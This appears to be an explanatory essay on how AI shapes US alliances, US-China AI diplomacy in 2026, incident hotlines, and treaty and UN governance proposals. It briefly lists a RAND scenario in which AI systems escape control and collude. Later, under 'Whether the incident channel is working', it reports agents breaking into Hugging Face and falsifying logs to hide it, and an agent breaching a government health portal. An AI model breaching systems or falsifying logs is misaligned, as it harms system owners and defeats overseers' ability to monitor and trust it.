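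American allies are very unlikely to bomb American data centres. They could instead use their chokepoints, for example by delaying repairs to ASML machines in American factories. Threatening to do so would work only while the American lead depended on those machines, so the allies would have to make the threat before anyone knew whether the lead would become decisive. Each ally would also prefer another country to risk angering Washington.

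America's allies might not want to unite against the United States. During the American nuclear monopoly, Western European governments asked for more American protection because the Soviet army worried them more than the American bomb did. If Walt is right, allies would turn against a dominant United States only if it frightened them more than China did. China has a much stronger motive to stop an American lead, but CNAS finds that AGI is not yet the main goal of Chinese AI in the way it is in Silicon Valley. A government that does not expect AGI soon has little reason to sabotage another country's effort to build it.

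### An allied project to build the most advanced AI

The United States could also share its lead in AI with its allies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together. It would start with a pilot project and grow if the pilot went well. Later it would absorb the remaining separate projects and make agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country.

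Members would join largely to get advanced chips. Belfield pairs the project with a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. A country outside the system would find it very hard to train a leading model.

The plan depends on better AI continuing to require much more computing power. Belfield expects that a single training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Few governments could afford that alone. If somebody found a way to train equally good models cheaply, or on computers scattered around the world, members would have less reason to stay in the alliance and outsiders would have less reason to obey it. Belfield accepts that such changes would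 weaken the case for the plan.

In Snyder's terms, a joint project should make abandonment less likely, because the United States would have to break up its own AI programme to cut off an ally. But Britain's experience after 1943 suggests that contributing scientists and money is not enough. Allies would be safer if some of the data centres stood on their territory, or if running the finished model required several governments' permission. They would also face a greater risk of entrapment. If China saw the project as a bid for dominance, it would have as much reason to attack a data centre in Japan as one in Texas.

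Washington would have to give up some control, and it may refuse. Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the United States was setting up a network of AI safety institutes with its allies. Two years later the White House was asking companies to keep new models from the British institute, at least for a while. The best time for allies to negotiate a share is probably while Washington still needs their machines and factories.

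### Which assumptions drive the forecasts

The RAND study shows how much these forecasts depend on their assumptions. Pavel and colleagues chose the eight scenarios for importance rather than likelihood, so the number in which alliances weaken doesn't show how likely they are to weaken.

| RAND scenario | Main assumption | What it would mean for alliances |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | AI favours neither attackers nor defenders, and the chip supply chain remains international | Washington needs its allies to keep chips from China |
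| Cold War 2 | AGI stays expensive, and the United States and China are about equal | Each tries to lock other countries into its AI |
| The Wild Frontier | AGI is cheap and spreads easily | Allies can get AGI without Washington |
| The Corked Bottle | An accident frightens governments early enough | The two rivals sign a treaty, and both evade it |
| The New '90s | AI favours attackers, and the United States hardly needs other countries | Washington decides who gets access |
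| Authoritarian Advantage | AGI suits authoritarian governments | American protectionism strains alliances |
| The AGI Coup | AI systems escape control and work together | Governments lose power to the AI systems |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | China expects to fall behind for good | Allies near Taiwan risk being drawn into a war |

The first and fifth scenarios both leave the United States in the lead, but allies are essential in one and nearly irrelevant in the other. Much of the difference comes from how far the United States relies on other countries for the inputs to AI. Today it relies on them heavily, so its position is closer to the last row of the bargaining example than to the row above it. That could change if American factories could make leading chips and the machines used to produce them. Very capable AI might speed this up, but the factories would still need to be built.

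The cost of AI matters most in the "Wild Frontier" scenario. If AGI became cheap, neither Washington nor Beijing could reward a partner with access or punish it by withdrawing access. Alliances would then depend on older factors such as troops, trade and geography. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that if more countries developed advanced AI, the United States and China could no longer count on bringing their allies into an agreement to restrain the technology.

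Whether people can control superintelligence matters even more. Supporters of what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine think humanity would lose control of it, in which case it would hardly matter whose allies built it. A government that believed this would want every leading developer to stop, including those on its own side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches such a deal, with the United States and China leading a coalition and initially sitting alone on its governing council. In the bargaining example, the two countries would together have 80%, enough to win without anyone else.

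Amadori and colleagues call their third group the replacement doctrine. Its members expect AI to do much of the work humans do now but not to overturn military power. If they are right, alliances will probably change slowly, for the kinds of reasons Walt and Snyder describe. Governments can't yet tell which doctrine is right, but they can watch where the United States gets its chips and chipmaking machines. Those sources would probably change years before the country could do without its allies.

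## How the United States and China cooperate while competing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their governments agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents. The two governments have something to negotiate because not every American gain in AI is an equal loss for China. But they have agreed on less than some American officials suggest, and neither has publicly given up any advantage in AI to get a deal.

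### The security dilemma

A state that tries to make itself safer can make its rival less safe. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. Suppose the United States trains a model to find flaws in the software of its own power stations so that engineers can fix them. The same model could find flaws in the software of Chinese power stations. The Chinese government can't be sure which use Washington intends, so it trains a similar model, which gives Washington more to fear. Both governments have then spent a lot of money without becoming safer, even if neither wanted to attack.

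Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Experts disagree about whether AI favours attackers, but it clearly meets the second condition.

Rivals caught in a security dilemma can both gain from a limit. Suppose the United States and China can each either accept a limit on some dangerous use of AI or race ahead without one. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets, and the second is what China gets.

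| | China accepts the limit | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States accepts the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each get a payoff of 3 if both accept the limit and only 1 if both race. Yet the United States raises its payoff by 1 if it races, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. So without a way to detect cheating, both countries race.

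Now suppose the rival has a probability d of noticing the cheating in time and racing too, so that both get 1. A cheat can then expect 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if d is above one third.

Governments also care about their lead over each other. We can include this by subtracting from each government's payoff a share w of its rival's payoff. Keeping the limit is then worth 3(1 − w) to each, cheating undetected is still worth 4, and being caught cheating is worth 1 − w. The limit holds if the chance of detection, d, is greater than (1 + 3w) ÷ (3 + w).

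| Weight on the rival's gain (w) | Both accept the limit | Both race | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No limit is worth having |

The contest is zero-sum only in the last row of the table. In the other rows, both governments gain from a limit, but the more they care about staying ahead, the better each needs to be at detecting the other's violations.

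### The 1963 hotline

Some measures help both rivals without tempting either to cheat. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one important letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. In June 1963 the Soviet and American governments agreed to connect Moscow and Washington directly by teleprinter, and the line opened ten weeks later, on 30 August.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was meant to stop one government from mistaking the other's actions for an attack, and neither side gave up any missiles to set it up. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, and American planes took off toward the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying.

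A hotline between the two governments works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### From Lima to Washington

When Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. Neither had much reason to break it, because letting a computer launch missiles brings little advantage and a mistake could destroy both countries. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI risks in Geneva that May, but held no second round before Biden left office.

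A few days after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry said that he and Xi had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would hold a formal dialogue on the subject (South China Morning Post, 2026). Both governments claimed to have achieved "stability", but Zongyuan Zoe Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their accounts of the summit and found that they meant different things by the word. Washington stressed business deals, while Beijing stressed a new doctrine for the relationship.

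Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first session between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Bessent proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported. The talks therefore left out the AI issue on which the two sides disagree most.

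At the end of Xi's later visit to Washington, the two governments published almost identical sentences about AI, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, another session in November, and a communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. This is the firmest AI agreement of the year because both governments put the same promises in writing.

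The leaders' own remarks were less consistent. Hours before the talks, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Department of Justice was the only guardrail needed. *‘Always under human control’: Xi takes a US-China AI dialogue to Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in China's account, Trump told Xi the two countries should strengthen cooperation on AI. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning. After the summit, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was ahead by at least a year, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. Most measurements show a smaller lead, and a president who believes the country is that far ahead has less reason to accept a limit.

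China did not ask for a slowdown either. Its foreign ministry had dismissed calls from American technology executives to pace AI development as "fear-mongering".

News outlets agreed that the summit had achieved little. CBS News reported no major breakthroughs, though it quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the two countries might not be able to achieve much more given their relationship.

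### What happened in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He added that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He met Xi later that day.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military AI or the incident channel.

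American officials described more. Bessent told CNBC the next day that both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump announced on the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a different phrase and doesn't say who used it.)

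Neither claim has the same standing as the September texts. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin that day did produce a joint declaration, which repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war. The leaders thus put one security commitment in writing in Shenzhen, but not the one on military AI. Bessent may still be describing the conversation accurately, since China's account is vaguer than his but consistent with it.

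The promise would also need to define human involvement. The Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, asks whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In Iran, AI helped to choose 1,000 or more targets in a day. One officer approving all of them would have had less than a minute and a half for each. The promise would rule out very little if approval that brief counted as human involvement.

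If the promise did require careful human decisions, both sides would be tempted to break it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. A force that waits for a human may lose to one that doesn't, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a person or a program gave the order. Limits fail when cheating brings a large advantage and is hard to detect. The nuclear promise of 2024 is just as hard to check, but either side would gain much less by breaking it.

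Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The United States tightened its controls on advanced chips three days before the summit.

### Whether the incident channel is working

By early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel was working. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted in September that the White House had set no starting date and neither side had said which incidents would count or what information it would share. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Officials were due to settle details in Shenzhen, but neither Xinhua's account nor Trump's remarks afterwards mention any details.

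Ten weeks have passed since the September announcement of the AI channel, as long as it took to get the 1963 hotline running. But the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on the equipment and cable route when they signed the hotline agreement. The AI channel is also harder to set up because its users need to know what to report.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy consultant Paul Triolo explains what the planned channel still needs. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, so that it knows about them and can warn the other. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would need technical staff to judge this. Triolo thinks one likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country.

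Such accidents have already happened. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

If agents like these shut down a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would trace the attack to American servers and might reasonably conclude that the US government was behind it. A prompt warning with technical details could help the hospitals recover and dissuade Beijing from retaliating, which would benefit both countries.

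However, sending the warning would reveal to Beijing that an American company has lost control of a model, and perhaps what the model can do. Beijing might also suspect that Washington was passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. A government that had sent honest warnings about small incidents for years would be easier to believe, which is a reason to start sending them before anything serious happens.

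The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Good tests help whoever uses them, but some also show how to make a model more dangerous. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon has to include a lot of information about building one.

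The United States and China have both said in writing that they want to avoid the same accidents. This is evidence against the claim that their contest is zero-sum, even though their alert system is not yet working. But the system doesn't require either country to build less, so it is only weak evidence about what either would give up.

### A treaty run by two powers

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a much more ambitious proposal. The American group expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes stopping the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

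The main limit is on the number of operations used to train a model. Developers could not use more than 10²⁴. They would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could train freely below 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so training another model on that scale would be illegal.

Governments would enforce this by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. If each chip does 10¹⁵ operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could keep working, but a secret attempt to train a large model would take far too long. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because they might let developers build dangerous models with fewer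 chips.

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would carry out the checks. The two countries would offer others security and access to AI infrastructure to join, and would pressure those that refused, with sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, members could disrupt a dangerous project.

This arrangement would be bipolar because the two strongest states would make the decisions, but it would not be a contest between blocs. Both states would lead the same group, and Japan and Pakistan would answer to the same council.

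The proposal acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, which might also expose secrets to inspectors and currently lacks political support. Trump's refusal to slow AI development and Beijing's complaint about fear-mongering confirm the last point.

Hidden chips are also hard to detect. Epoch AI's highest estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times its lowest, and inspectors who had to find groups of 17 chips would need to do far better. They would have powers that outside researchers lack, such as surprise inspections and access to company records, and the largest hidden sites would be the easiest to find because they use so much electricity. Even so, governments that care greatly about their relative position would need a detection rate that nobody has yet shown to be possible.

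### What the treaty would mean for other states

Other states lose bargaining power when Washington and Beijing can settle matters between themselves. Kazakhstan can currently ask both for data centres and investment because each fears losing it to the other. If the two jointly decided who could run large numbers of chips, Kazakhstan could not turn to one when the other refused. It could still choose which country's permitted products to buy.

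The suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines would keep more influence. The council would need Taiwan's help to count new chips, and could not easily prevent new factories without help from the Netherlands. The proposal allows the council to admit states with particular leverage over AI development, so the Dutch government could reasonably demand a seat in return for its help. Taiwan would find it much harder to get a seat, because China does not recognise it as a state.

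The two powers would also need other countries to comply. By the proposal's estimate, if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A country with a serious AI programme could therefore threaten to stay out, although it would risk sanctions from both powers at once.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how other states might react. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of it together during the Cold War. Kurt Georg Kiesinger, the West German chancellor, complained of "nuclear complicity" between the superpowers. India called the treaty discriminatory, refused to sign, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. But West Germany eventually joined, as did nearly every other country, partly because each was safer if its neighbours had no nuclear weapons.

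An AI treaty would be fairer than the nuclear one in one respect, because the United States and China would also have to stop, while the nuclear powers kept their weapons. But the two countries would still be in charge of everyone else's computing. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Pakistan belongs to WAICO, so China could not assume that its partners would join such a deal.

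A treaty between the United States and China to prevent superintelligence would worry American allies. Washington would depend on Beijing to comply, so it would have another reason, besides its need for Chinese rare earths, not to anger Beijing over Taiwan or Japan. In Snyder's terms, the treaty would increase Japan's fear of abandonment, though it would also reduce the danger of a war that drew Japan in.

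### Rules made by more countries

Mark Carney told the Shenzhen gathering on 18 November that the lack of global AI governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Countries like Canada would help write the rules for these frameworks, unlike those of the two-power treaty.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to all member states. It scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The two bodies can establish facts that governments accept and give small countries a say before large ones settle matters, but they cannot inspect data centres or give orders to companies.

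In February 2026, states voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that states follow their bloc leader on AI, though the allies risked little, since the panel can't bind anyone.

American opposition limits what the UN can do. Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with something everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to check each other's promises, and then set up a worldwide alert system. That plan and the US-China channel could support each other, since an alert format that worked between the two largest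 AI powers would be easy to extend to others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the two to talk, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

Britain is trying a smaller group, the G20, whose chair it takes over from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the members to agree on a safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The United States and China are both members, and he would need them to agree. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, quotes a person familiar with the plan who says success would be a huge victory for the middle powers. Burnham is expected to begin with private talks after the Miami summit later this month, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year.
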